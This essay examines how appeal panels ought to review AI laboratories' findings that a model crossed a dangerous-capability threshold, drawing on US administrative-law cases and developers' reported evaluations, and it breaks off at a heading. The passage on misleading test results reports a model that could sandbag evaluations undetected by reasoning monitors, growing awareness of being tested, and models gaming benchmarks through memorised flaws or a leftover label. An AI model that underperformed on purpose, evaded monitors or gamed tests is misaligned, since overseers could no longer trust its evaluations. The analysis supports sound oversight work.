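# Deference or Fresh Review: How Appeal Bodies Should Treat Technical Safety Judgments About AI

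## What does an appeal body decide when a safety finding is challenged?

Public agencies make technical findings, such as that a drug is unsafe, an aircraft design has a flaw, or an invention is too obvious to patent. Those who lose by a finding can usually challenge it before an appeal body, which is a court, board or panel that can uphold the decision, cancel it, replace it or send it back. The members of that body often know less about the science than the people who decided first, and how far they should trust the first decision is an old problem in administrative law. Lawyers handle it through a *standard of review*, which sets how wrong a decision must be before the appeal body may interfere with it. *Deference* means giving weight to the first decision because of who made it. Under *de novo review*, the appeal body gives the first decision no weight and decides the question afresh.

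The largest AI developers now make findings of this kind about their own models. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which restrictions take effect, and then judge whether a model has reached one. Suppose a laboratory has its own safety authority, an expert body that can order a stop. Partway through a training run, the authority finds that the model can give a beginner enough help towards a biological weapon to cross the laboratory's threshold. It bases this finding on a trial that compared beginners working with and without the model, and on its biologists' reading of the transcripts. It halts the run, which leaves thousands of processors idle. The project team appeals to a panel, arguing that the trial tasks were too easy and that a good textbook would have helped the beginners just as much.

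That laboratory is invented, but a real company has paused work on similar grounds. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company reported that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold.

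An appeal is narrower than a power to overrule, because an appeal body must find a mistake in the decision. The standard of review determines what kind of mistake it looks for. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement between states, would give each member of an executive council a veto over a technical body's decisions, which the member could use without finding a mistake.

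The panel in the laboratory's case has to decide whether the safety authority had the power to halt the run, what the words of the threshold mean, whether the model reached it, and whether a complete halt was the right response. The same standard of review need not apply to all four questions. Bolinder (2026) explains in *Dodging Chevron’s Redux* that judges in the United States first decide for themselves what the law means and whether the agency acted within it, and only then review the agency's judgment deferentially. The choice of standard is hardest on the question of whether the model reached the threshold, where the experts' advantage over the panel is also greatest.

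### The ladder of standards

The standards run from the loosest check to the closest.

| Standard of review | What the appeal body asks |
|---|---|
| No review | Nothing; the safety authority's finding is final |
| Arbitrary and capricious | Did the authority consider the relevant evidence and explain its choice rationally? |
| Manifest error | Does the evidence make the authority's assessment implausible? |
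| Substantial evidence | Could a reasonable mind accept this evidence as enough to support the finding? |
| Clear error | Do we have a firm conviction that the authority made a mistake? |
| De novo | In our own judgment, did the model cross the threshold? |

Three of these rungs (arbitrary and capricious, substantial evidence, de novo) appear in the United States Code's *Scope of review* (2011), which governs how federal courts review agency decisions. Clear error is the American standard for appeals from a trial judge's findings of fact. Manifest error is the EU courts' test for complex technical judgments, and its place among the American rungs is only approximate. A complete absence of review is rare. Bolinder recounts a 1936 dispute over an annuity in which the Supreme Court accepted that the government could close the courts to claims against itself, but said it would presume some review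 was available unless Congress had used "compelling language" to rule it out.

Suppose the panel shares the project team's doubts about the easy tasks. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the team still loses if the safety authority considered the objection and gave a sensible reason for rejecting it. Bolinder quotes Justice Cardozo, also from 1936: "Error or unwisdom is not equivalent to abuse." Under substantial evidence review, the team loses if a reasonable expert could have found the trial results sufficient. The team has a better chance under clear error review, but the panel must be firmly convinced that the authority was wrong, not merely doubtful. Under de novo review, the panel acts on its own view.

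The two middle standards, substantial evidence and clear error, differ little in practice. In *Dickinson v. Zurko* (1999), the Patent Office had refused a patent for a method of improving computer security because it considered the method obvious. A specialised appeals court reviewed the refusal for clear error and sided with the applicants. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the appeals court should have used the somewhat looser standards that apply to agencies, but said the difference was so fine that, apart from this case, it had found no instance of a court conceding that the other standard would have changed the result. A judge who believed in 1971 that he had found one later corrected himself. The lack of such concessions is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges seldom have any reason to write one. Still, the two standards are plainly much closer to each other than either is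 to a fresh decision.

The U.S. Supreme Court thought the label often mattered less than other things, such as how far a finding depended on expertise and whether the agency had checked it internally. It looked at 89 patent appeals from before 1946. In more than three-quarters of them, the reviewing court had based its deference partly on the agreement of two or more tribunals inside the Patent Office. A laboratory can build the same kind of check. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* is a Chinese news report on guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026. Under one rule it describes, a colleague from outside the training team must write a dissenting report on each safety argument, and the training team must reply. If the safety authority had put its biological-weapons finding through a similar check, the panel would have better grounds for trusting it, whatever standard applied.

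### Proof, burden and record

Three other rules affect the outcome as much as the standard of review does, and people often run them together with it.

The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be before the safety authority may make a finding. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard is very lenient. Under it, the company acted on preliminary evaluations without concluding that Astra had reached the threshold. A stricter standard would have required evidence that Astra had more likely than not reached it.

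The *burden of proof* determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI's monitoring rules from August 2026 place it on those who want to continue. After a highest-priority alert, OpenAI expects on-call staff to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a design for a single government-run effort to build human-level AI, places the burden on the same side. Any staff member can trigger an initial halt, and to restart, the technical team must present an expert board with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for this sort of documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

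The burden of proof can fall on a different party on appeal. *Zurko* cites an 1894 patent dispute in which the Supreme Court held that a person attacking the Patent Office's finding had to bring evidence that carried "thorough conviction", and that if there was doubt, the Office's decision stood. The project team could therefore have to prove to the safety authority that the run is safe, and then prove to the panel that the authority was wrong.

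An appeal also depends on the *record*, which is the evidence the panel may consider. US courts normally judge an agency on the evidence the agency had before it. Suppose the project team has since repeated the trial with harder tasks, and the beginners did no better with the model than without it. If the record is closed, the panel must ignore the new trial and ask only whether the finding was sound on the old one. If the panel admits the new trial, it has no earlier judgment of that evidence to defer to, because the safety authority never assessed it. American patent law offered both routes at the time of *Zurko*. A rejected applicant could go straight to the appeals court on the existing record, or first to a trial judge with new evidence, and the U.S. Supreme Court observed that new evidence made that judge a finder of fact.

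The standard of proof and the standard of review can offset each other exactly. Courts do not put numbers on these standards, so the figures here are only an illustration. Suppose the safety authority may halt a run only if the probability of danger is at least *t*, and the panel's own estimate of that probability is *q*. Under de novo review, the halt survives if *q* is at least *t*. Under deferential review, the panel also accepts estimates up to *d* higher than its own, the range a reasonable expert could hold, so the halt survives if *q* + *d* is at least *t*. The table gives the lowest panel estimate at which the halt still stands.

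| | Fresh review (*d* = 0) | Deferential review (*d* = 20 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient proof (*t* = 30%) | 30% | 10% |
| Strict proof (*t* = 50%) | 50% | 30% |

Lenient proof with fresh review and strict proof with deferential review set the same minimum probability for upholding a halt. If the panel in the laboratory's case puts the chance that the model crossed the threshold at 35 per cent, the halt stands under both combinations. It would be overturned only under strict proof with fresh review. A laboratory can therefore announce searching, independent appeals without making its halts easier to overturn.

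The two arrangements differ in two ways. First, an authority that needs only 30 per cent will halt more runs than one that needs 50. Second, deference makes any decision by the authority harder to overturn, including a decision to let a run continue. If the safety authority had cleared the model and a biologist had appealed, the same tolerance of 20 points would have worked against caution, because with *t* at 50 per cent the panel could have overturned the clearance only if its own estimate reached 70. A lower standard of proof favours stopping whether the authority halted the run or cleared it. Anyone who mainly wants to avoid missing a dangerous model should therefore adjust the standard of proof and the burden, and choose the standard of review on other grounds.

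### What the appeal body can order

If the panel finds no error of the relevant kind, it upholds the halt. Otherwise it can cancel the halt, send the matter back to the safety authority for a new decision (remand), or replace the finding with its own. US courts reviewing agencies mostly cancel or remand, because the statute directs them to "hold unlawful and set aside" a defective decision and they may not supply reasons the agency left out.

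A remand does not mean that the model is safe. If the panel sends the case back because the safety authority never addressed the point about textbooks, the authority can address it and order the same halt again. In a similar case in the 1940s, the US Supreme Court rejected an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission because the Commission had misread the law it relied on. The Commission then based the order on its own administrative powers, and the Court upheld it. Until the authority makes its new decision, someone has to decide whether the run stays halted, and that may matter more to the project team than the ruling itself.

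Cancelling a decision can also have only a temporary effect. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of legal powers to halt dangerous activities, describes the six-month ban on deepwater drilling that the US Department of the Interior imposed after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010. A court blocked the ban as too broad because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the ban and issued a second one with the same effect. The trial judge treated this as contempt of court, but a higher court disagreed, holding that the first ruling applied only to the first ban. For AI, Perez proposes that orders to stop should state their reasons, name the conditions for resuming, and expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that they are needed. The agency would then have to review its orders even if nobody appealed.

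Replacement is the most powerful remedy and requires the most from the panel. The panel would have to find for itself that the model stayed below the threshold, or write a narrower order, such as one that lets training continue without the biology data. Either task requires people who can interpret the trial.

### Judges or experts, and how far to trust the first decision

A generalist court is independent and practised at spotting gaps in an argument, but it can get the science wrong. Hammond (2024), in *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, points to a 2023 Supreme Court ruling under which the Clean Water Act covers a wetland only if it has a continuous surface connection to a waterway, a test that ignores groundwater. The Court was interpreting a statute in that case, not checking a laboratory result. An expert board is less likely to make such mistakes. Hastings-Woodhouse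 uses the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for staff who disagree with a safety decision as one model. Three people with technical knowledge, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, review the dispute. Such a board would be hard to staff for AI because few people understand both biological weapons and language models, and those few are likely to have worked with one side or the other. In *Zurko* the Supreme Court suggested that a reviewing court's own experience of the field might improve review more than a stricter standard would. If so, those who set up an appeal panel should choose its members at least as carefully as they word its standard of review.

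The case for deference starts with expertise. The safety authority ran the trial and its staff do this work every day, so when an outside panel disagrees with them, the panel is more often mistaken. Speed is also a reason to defer, though a weaker one than it might seem. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company's central system for stopping models halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. No appeal is that fast, so review nearly always comes after the stop, and a light standard of review shortens the uncertainty that follows. Hammond adds that agencies answer to elected politicians and judges do not, so judges should hesitate before replacing an agency's policy with their own. Nobody is elected inside a private company, so this accountability argument applies there only if the safety authority is the body that must answer for a disaster.

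Those who want a fresh decision reply that experts make mistakes too, and that a deferential standard leaves more of those mistakes uncorrected. The New York Intellectual Property Law Association made this argument in its brief supporting the patent applicants in *Dickinson v. Zurko*. A second concern is bias. A body whose job is to find danger may be too quick to find it, while one that depends on the laboratory's management for its budget may be too slow. The third is overreach, where an authority with good reason to worry about one activity also stops many others. Perez notes that after the drilling ban, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

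## What goes into a finding that an AI capability threshold was crossed?

An appeal panel has to separate the judgments within a *threshold finding* (the safety authority's conclusion that an AI system has reached a capability threshold) before it can tell how far to trust the finding. In the laboratory's case there are four. The authority had to decide what the threshold's wording means, such as whether "enough help" means more help than a textbook gives or more than no help at all. It had to establish what the trial measured, which depends on how the graders marked the work and how well the beginners used the model. It had to infer something about real danger from that measurement, since success at practice tasks falls far short of producing a weapon. And it had to decide how much doubt it could tolerate.

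Expertise helps with some of the four more than others. Biologists and statisticians have a clear advantage in judging the measurement and what it implies. They have less of an advantage on the meaning of the words, which a court may treat as a question of law. The tolerance for doubt is the standard of proof, and they have no special authority to choose it. The project team's two objections also concern different parts of the finding. The complaint that the tasks were too easy is about the inference from the trial to real danger. The complaint about the textbook is partly about the meaning of the words, because if the threshold means help beyond what anyone can buy in a bookshop, the trial used the wrong comparison group.

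### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 before deciding whether the model needed them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels. The baseline, ASL-2, included training models to refuse dangerous weapons requests and guarding against opportunistic theft of the model. ASL-3 protections had to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. The stricter level applied if a model reached a capability threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it.

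Anthropic's tests, listed in the model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), included a trial of how much the model helped people acquire a biological weapon, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from it, and several sets of virology tasks. Anthropic later said that because the results were improving, it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons.

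Under a rule like this, uncertainty alone triggers the protections. Proving that Opus 4 was probably below the threshold would not have shown that Anthropic broke its own policy. An appellant would have had to show that the model was "sufficiently far" below it, a distance with no numerical definition.

OpenAI reasoned the same way two months later about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. It rated the product "High" for biological risk, a level it defined as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT agent system card* called the rating precautionary and acknowledged that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. Fortune (2025) quoted a staff member who could not say for sure that the model had the ability but thought releasing it without full safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

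Both companies released their models. A mistaken finding meant some extra refusals and some harmless conversations flagged for expert review, so few people had reason to contest the lenient standard. Halting a training run is a far more serious consequence, and a project team would fight the same standard much harder.

### Biology tests on GPT-6 Astra

The 2025 decisions show more about how much doubt the developers tolerated than about how they got from test results to a conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives enough numbers to trace that reasoning. The High threshold in biology now covers models that give novices meaningful assistance in creating known severe threats. OpenAI hypothesizes that a novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. It therefore tested Astra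 on four sets of laboratory questions and chose an "indicative threshold" for each, usually the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions, some with images) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
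| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted three of the four results as above the line and concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High. On the raw scores, only two are above. The third is the tacit-knowledge set, where Astra often declined to answer and OpenAI counted every refusal as a success. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16. It needed 48 correct answers to reach the line, so it would have had to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right. That is likely, given that it got 38 of the other 44 right, unless it tended to refuse the harder questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, drops refused questions when scoring its own tests. That method would give 86 per cent here, still above the line. A panel with modest statistical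 help could check all of this.

The next step is harder to check because the tests compare the model with experts, while the threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model's help. Only OpenAI's hypothesis about laboratory skill connects the two. The company acknowledges that its conclusion may change with wet-lab uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do real laboratory work. It also suspects that two of the tests, tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols, have become too easy to be informative. Of the two remaining results, one is above its line and one is below.

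A finding that a model is *below* a threshold has the same weak points. OpenAI's Critical level in biology covers helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra scored below the cutoff on all four current tests for that level. It came closest on predicting which variants of a viral shell would package successfully, scoring 0.528 against a cutoff of 0.600. For the other three tests, OpenAI wrote that setting any cutoff was difficult, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A biologist appealing the clearance could reasonably challenge the cutoffs without disputing the scores.

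### Cyberattack tests on the same model

A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack skill in either of two ways. The first is to find and exploit, without human intervention, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. When OpenAI paused work on Astra in August, it could not rule out that the model met the threshold. By 1 September, it had concluded that the model did (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

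Much of the new evidence came from two supervised attacks described in OpenAI's system card. Experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel and told it to break in, but offered no ideas of their own. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, a security company, ran its own tests and reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

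A team could contest the finding on several grounds. OpenAI's experts tested two products, and the first condition requires "many". A browser may or may not be a critical system. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", or OpenAI may have pushed the model harder, since it let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once. These objections don't show that the finding was wrong, because a model that breaks into a major browser and an operating system in a few days can probably break into other things. Nobody disputes that the attacks worked, so the argument would be about the threshold's wording and how far two successes generalise. A panel can follow that argument without being able to write an exploit.

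### Findings from the autumn of 2026

Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyberattacks and High for both biology and AI self-improvement. It is the first model OpenAI has released outside the company with a High rating for self-improvement. In early September, OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra below the High threshold for self-improvement, partly because the model scored 78 per cent at finding real bugs in the company's research experiments, which was below the indicative level.

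Some of the newer evidence has no set threshold for concern. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI as saying it does not yet know what result would be worrying on a simulated laboratory task. In another exercise, two experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of the model without its usual refusals. They judged it weak at combining known concepts into anything new. OpenAI kept the details secret because publishing them could be dangerous. An appeal body could test the experts' judgment only if its members had access to the secret material and the knowledge to interpret it.

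A similar difficulty arises with CB-2, Anthropic's most demanding biological threshold, which concerns whether a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence from outside, noted that this conclusion depended heavily on evaluations that people ran by hand. The newest automated test for CB-2 it knew of dated from May 2026. Human testers can notice things that a question set misses, but a later reviewer then has to weigh their opinions, with few scores to recalculate.

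The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research, so an appeal body would need to know which version was in force on the day of the finding. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's policy since February 2026 has put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic has also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and explained in the August report that recent incidents had made it less certain. A rating like "low" may well describe the situation more honestly than a yes or no, but it is harder to appeal against, because a panel would struggle to say what would make it false, as it could for a claim like "the success rate doubled".

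A finding that a model crossed a capability threshold can cover several products that an order might reasonably treat differently. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

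### How much doubt to tolerate

To illustrate the effect of the fourth judgment, suppose the invented laboratory's threshold is a doubling of beginners' success rate. In the trial, 12 of 30 beginners succeed with the model (40 per cent) and 5 of 30 succeed without it (about 17 per cent), a ratio of 2.4. With so few people, chance could have changed that ratio a lot. The usual approximation gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.96 to 6.0. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio in about 95 of 100 such trials.

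| Rule for making the finding | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | Is 2.4 at least 2? | Crossed |
| Cannot rule out | Does the interval reach 2 or more? | Crossed |
| Demonstrated with confidence | Is the whole interval at 2 or above? | Not crossed |

The safety authority and the project team could agree on every fact about the trial and still disagree about the finding. If the panel starts with no view about the ratio, the data make it about 65 per cent likely that the true figure is at least 2. That meets a standard of "more likely than not" but falls far short of 95 per cent confidence. The best estimate is also sensitive to grading errors. If the graders wrongly passed three of the twelve, the ratio falls to 1.8, below the threshold.

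With a trial this small, each of the two cautious-sounding rules nearly determines the finding in advance. Suppose the model had given no help and 5 of 30 had succeeded in each group. The interval would run from about 0.3 to 3.1, so the authority still could not rule out a doubling. It could clear the model only if two or fewer beginners succeeded with it, which would mean that the model made them worse. Under the opposite rule, at the trial's actual success rates, the laboratory would need about 750 people in each group to demonstrate a doubling with confidence. Whoever chooses the size of the trial therefore has much influence over the finding, and a panel should ask whether the trial could have produced the opposite one.

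### Why test results can mislead

The interval accounts only for chance. The test may also have measured the wrong thing, and a larger trial would not fix that.

Tests understate a model's ability when testers fail to draw it out, a problem known as weak elicitation. Testers may write poor prompts, allow too few attempts, or withhold tools that a real attacker would have. OpenAI therefore describes its evaluations as a lower bound, and notes that further training or longer runs could bring out abilities its testers did not see. In the invented trial, the beginners may have had an afternoon with the model, while a determined group would have months.

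A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on evaluations without being caught by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI had set out to make the model evade those monitors, so the result shows that Astra can do this, not that it does so unprompted. Still, Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested, and Anthropic's risk assessment lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Low scores are therefore weaker evidence than high ones, because a model can deliberately score below its ability but not above it.

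High scores can also mislead. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI found that on one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in using a different one it remembered from its training. OpenAI then built a new set of tasks from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, some intermediate versions of the model used a label the testers had left in the software to work out how many correct answers to expect.

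Even an accurate score can exaggerate the danger if the task is artificial. A test question about a failed experiment supplies the relevant facts and has a correct answer, whereas someone making a weapon has to obtain materials, repeat steps that fail for no obvious reason, and avoid attention for months. OpenAI retired another biology test partly because software graded the model's DNA designs by predicting how they would behave, and a model could score well by copying that software's mistakes. The safety authority could best answer the project team's complaint about easy tasks with evidence that people who do well on them also do well in a real laboratory.

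### The dispute over perplexity

Some of these difficulties would disappear if laboratories could agree on a simple measure. On 30 November 2026, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The yardstick they suggested, an idea of the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, was *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability *p*₁ to the first word that actually came next, *p*₂ to the second, and so on for *N* words, then

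perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N* ), where *n* = *N*.

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. A lower perplexity is better. The calculation needs no volunteers, expert graders or clever prompts. Two laboratories can compare results directly if they use the same text and count words in the same way.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to improve its performance at tasks such as writing software. The second stage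 can make a model much more capable without making it any better at predicting text, so a developer at the perplexity limit could still make its models more capable.

Perplexity would be easy to verify, but inferring danger from it would take many more steps. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how much they help a beginner with a virus. OpenAI proposed perplexity for pacing AI progress in general, where that difference matters less than it would for a biological threshold. If a laboratory wrote a perplexity limit into its rules, an appeal panel would have little to check beyond the arithmetic and the choice of text. A project team that thought its model was harmless would have to argue that to the people who wrote the rule.

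## How closely do US courts review an agency's scientific findings?

US judges have reviewed findings that resemble an AI threshold finding for about fifty years. Federal agencies have inferred cancers in people from tumours in rats, and the habits of all drivers from those of people who bought a particular small car. Inferring from a model's answers to laboratory questions that it could help someone build a real weapon is the same kind of reasoning.

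Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out three standards of review: arbitrary and capricious, substantial evidence, and de novo. Courts review most regulations and safety orders under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. They apply the substantial evidence standard when the agency decided after a formal hearing or when another statute calls for it. They seldom use de novo review, in which judges find the facts afresh. Section 706 also requires courts to take account of "prejudicial error", which means they disregard a mistake that made no difference to the result.

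By the 1970s Congress had given agencies the job of regulating air pollution, toxic chemicals and consumer products, and judges disagreed about how much science the old test required them to learn.

### Should judges study the science?

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), makers of lead additives challenged an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order to cut the lead in petrol in stages. The Clean Air Act let the agency restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. But people also take in lead from food, water and paint, so no study could isolate the harm from petrol. EPA combined several kinds of incomplete evidence, including estimates of how much airborne lead the body absorbs and surveys of lead in people's blood.

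The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agencies, upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that a significant risk of harm was enough, and that EPA could combine pieces of evidence that did not prove the point individually. The majority read the statute as setting a lenient standard of proof, which made the finding much easier to defend on review.

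Two judges who voted with Wright disagreed about how judges should do this work. David Bazelon thought that "technically illiterate judges" were dangerously unreliable reviewers of mathematics and science. He thought they would do more good by insisting on sound procedure, because an agency that had to disclose its data, answer its critics and air its internal disagreements would expose its mistakes to other scientists who could recognise them. Harold Leventhal replied that Congress had given agencies so much power partly because courts would check how they used it, and he preferred no review to a pretence of it. He thought judges therefore had to learn enough of the technical background to tell whether a decision was reasonable, without making the decision themselves.

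In the invented laboratory's case, a panel following Bazelon's approach would ask whether the safety authority had shown the project team its trial design and responded to the team's objections. A panel following Leventhal's would also ask whether 30 beginners in each group were enough, with a statistician's help if necessary. Bazelon's method protects against a panel's own mistakes, but it would uphold the decision of an authority that followed every step and then misread its results.

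The Supreme Court soon ruled out much of Bazelon's approach. In another 1976 case, Bazelon's court had rejected part of a rule on nuclear waste because it thought the agency's procedures were inadequate. As Justice O'Connor recounts in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 1978 and held that courts generally cannot require agencies to follow more procedures than the statutes do. The ruling limits judges, but a laboratory can still write Bazelon's procedures into its own rules.

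### Nuclear waste and the frontiers of science

The waste rule came back to the Supreme Court in 1983. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must consider a reactor's environmental effects before licensing it. To avoid arguing over the same effects in every case, it had published a table of standard figures for the effects of one year's fuel for a typical reactor. For long-lived waste, the table assumed that nothing would escape once the burial site was sealed. The Commission admitted that water might reach the waste after a shift in the rock, a meteor strike or human digging. It called its evidence that a suitable salt deposit could be found "tentative but favorable". The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that with a zero in the table, no licensing decision would take these doubts into account.

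The Court upheld the rule 8–0, and O'Connor's opinion gave three reasons. First, the Commission had adopted the figure only for licensing individual plants and was studying waste disposal separately. Second, other figures in the table were deliberately pessimistic, including one that assumed all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before anyone sealed the site. Third, the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a reviewing court "must generally be at its most deferential".

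Agency lawyers have quoted that last phrase ever since, but the case supports it less firmly than they suggest. Nobody before the Court seriously disputed the prediction that the waste would probably stay where it was. The argument was about whether each licensing board had to weigh the chance that it wouldn't.

Oddly, the principle also gives an agency the most trust where its science is least settled and experience has had the least chance to correct it. The United States, for instance, still has no permanent store for the waste from its power reactors. The better case for deference at the frontiers of science is that a judge has even less basis for a prediction. That is a good reason for a judge not to substitute a different prediction, but it doesn't excuse the judge from checking whether the agency was candid about its doubts. O'Connor did check, and she pointed to the Commission's published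 account of how a burial site might fail.

### Seat belts and airbags

Eighteen days later the Court decided *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the case that US lawyers cite most often for *hard-look review*, the more searching form of the arbitrariness test. Justice White listed four faults that normally make a rule arbitrary. The examples on the right are from the invented laboratory.

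| Fault | How a safety authority might commit it |
|---|---|
| It relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider | It halted the run partly to free processors for another team |
| It "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem" | It never responded to the point about textbooks |
| Its explanation contradicts the evidence | It wrote that beginners did better with the model on every task, when on some tasks they did worse |
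| Its conclusion is too implausible to reflect expertise or a difference of view | It found a large effect in a trial in which nobody in either group finished a task |

The case was about *passive restraints*, which protect people in a crash without their having to do anything. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts, and its road safety agency estimated that these could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The agency expected 60 per cent of new cars to have airbags, but by 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent of new cars, mostly belts that the owner could detach and leave off. The agency concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives, and repealed it. The insurance company State Farm sued to challenge the repeal.

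All nine justices agreed that the repeal was arbitrary. If detachable belts were useless, the obvious response was to require airbags, and the agency had not discussed that option at all. The carmakers' lawyers offered reasons against airbags in court, but the justices refused to consider reasons that the agency hadn't given. The justices also agreed that the agency should have explained why it would not require non-detachable belts.

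The justices split 5–4 on the detachable belts. Surveys had found that 34 per cent of drivers of Volkswagen Rabbits with ordinary belts wore them, compared with 84 per cent of those with automatic ones. The agency said it could not project these figures onto the whole country, because people who chose such cars were unusual and the cars had a device that stopped the engine from starting until the belt was fastened. A footnote in White's opinion weakens that explanation, noting that belt use still rose from 31 to 70 per cent in the Chevettes that General Motors sold in 1980, which had no such device. Even so, the majority let the agency decide whether the figures applied nationally, saying that courts should be most hesitant to intrude on this kind of judgment.

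The majority objected that the agency had overlooked forgetfulness when it said that it could not predict even a five-point rise in belt use. Many people fail to wear ordinary belts because they forget, but an automatic belt keeps working until someone disconnects it, so forgetful people would tend to stay belted. "Substantial uncertainty" might justify a repeal, White wrote, but the agency had to explain what the available evidence showed, and usually also why it was acting before looking for more. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought the explanation "by no means a model" but good enough. He added that a new administration may reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently from the last one.

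The requirement to justify acting before gathering more evidence has a limit. Bolinder describes a 2009 case about broadcasting rules in which the Court distinguished data an agency could easily have collected from data that nobody could obtain. An AI laboratory has to make the same distinction, because it can run a larger trial but can't ask volunteers to build and release a pathogen.

White also noted that the agency had enough reason to suspend the rule while it studied the alternatives, though not enough to abolish it. An authority's evidence can therefore justify a pause even when it is too weak to justify a permanent decision. According to a later Justice Department brief, the Secretary of Transportation then adopted a new standard that phased in passive restraints over four years from September 1986.

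### A ban that failed

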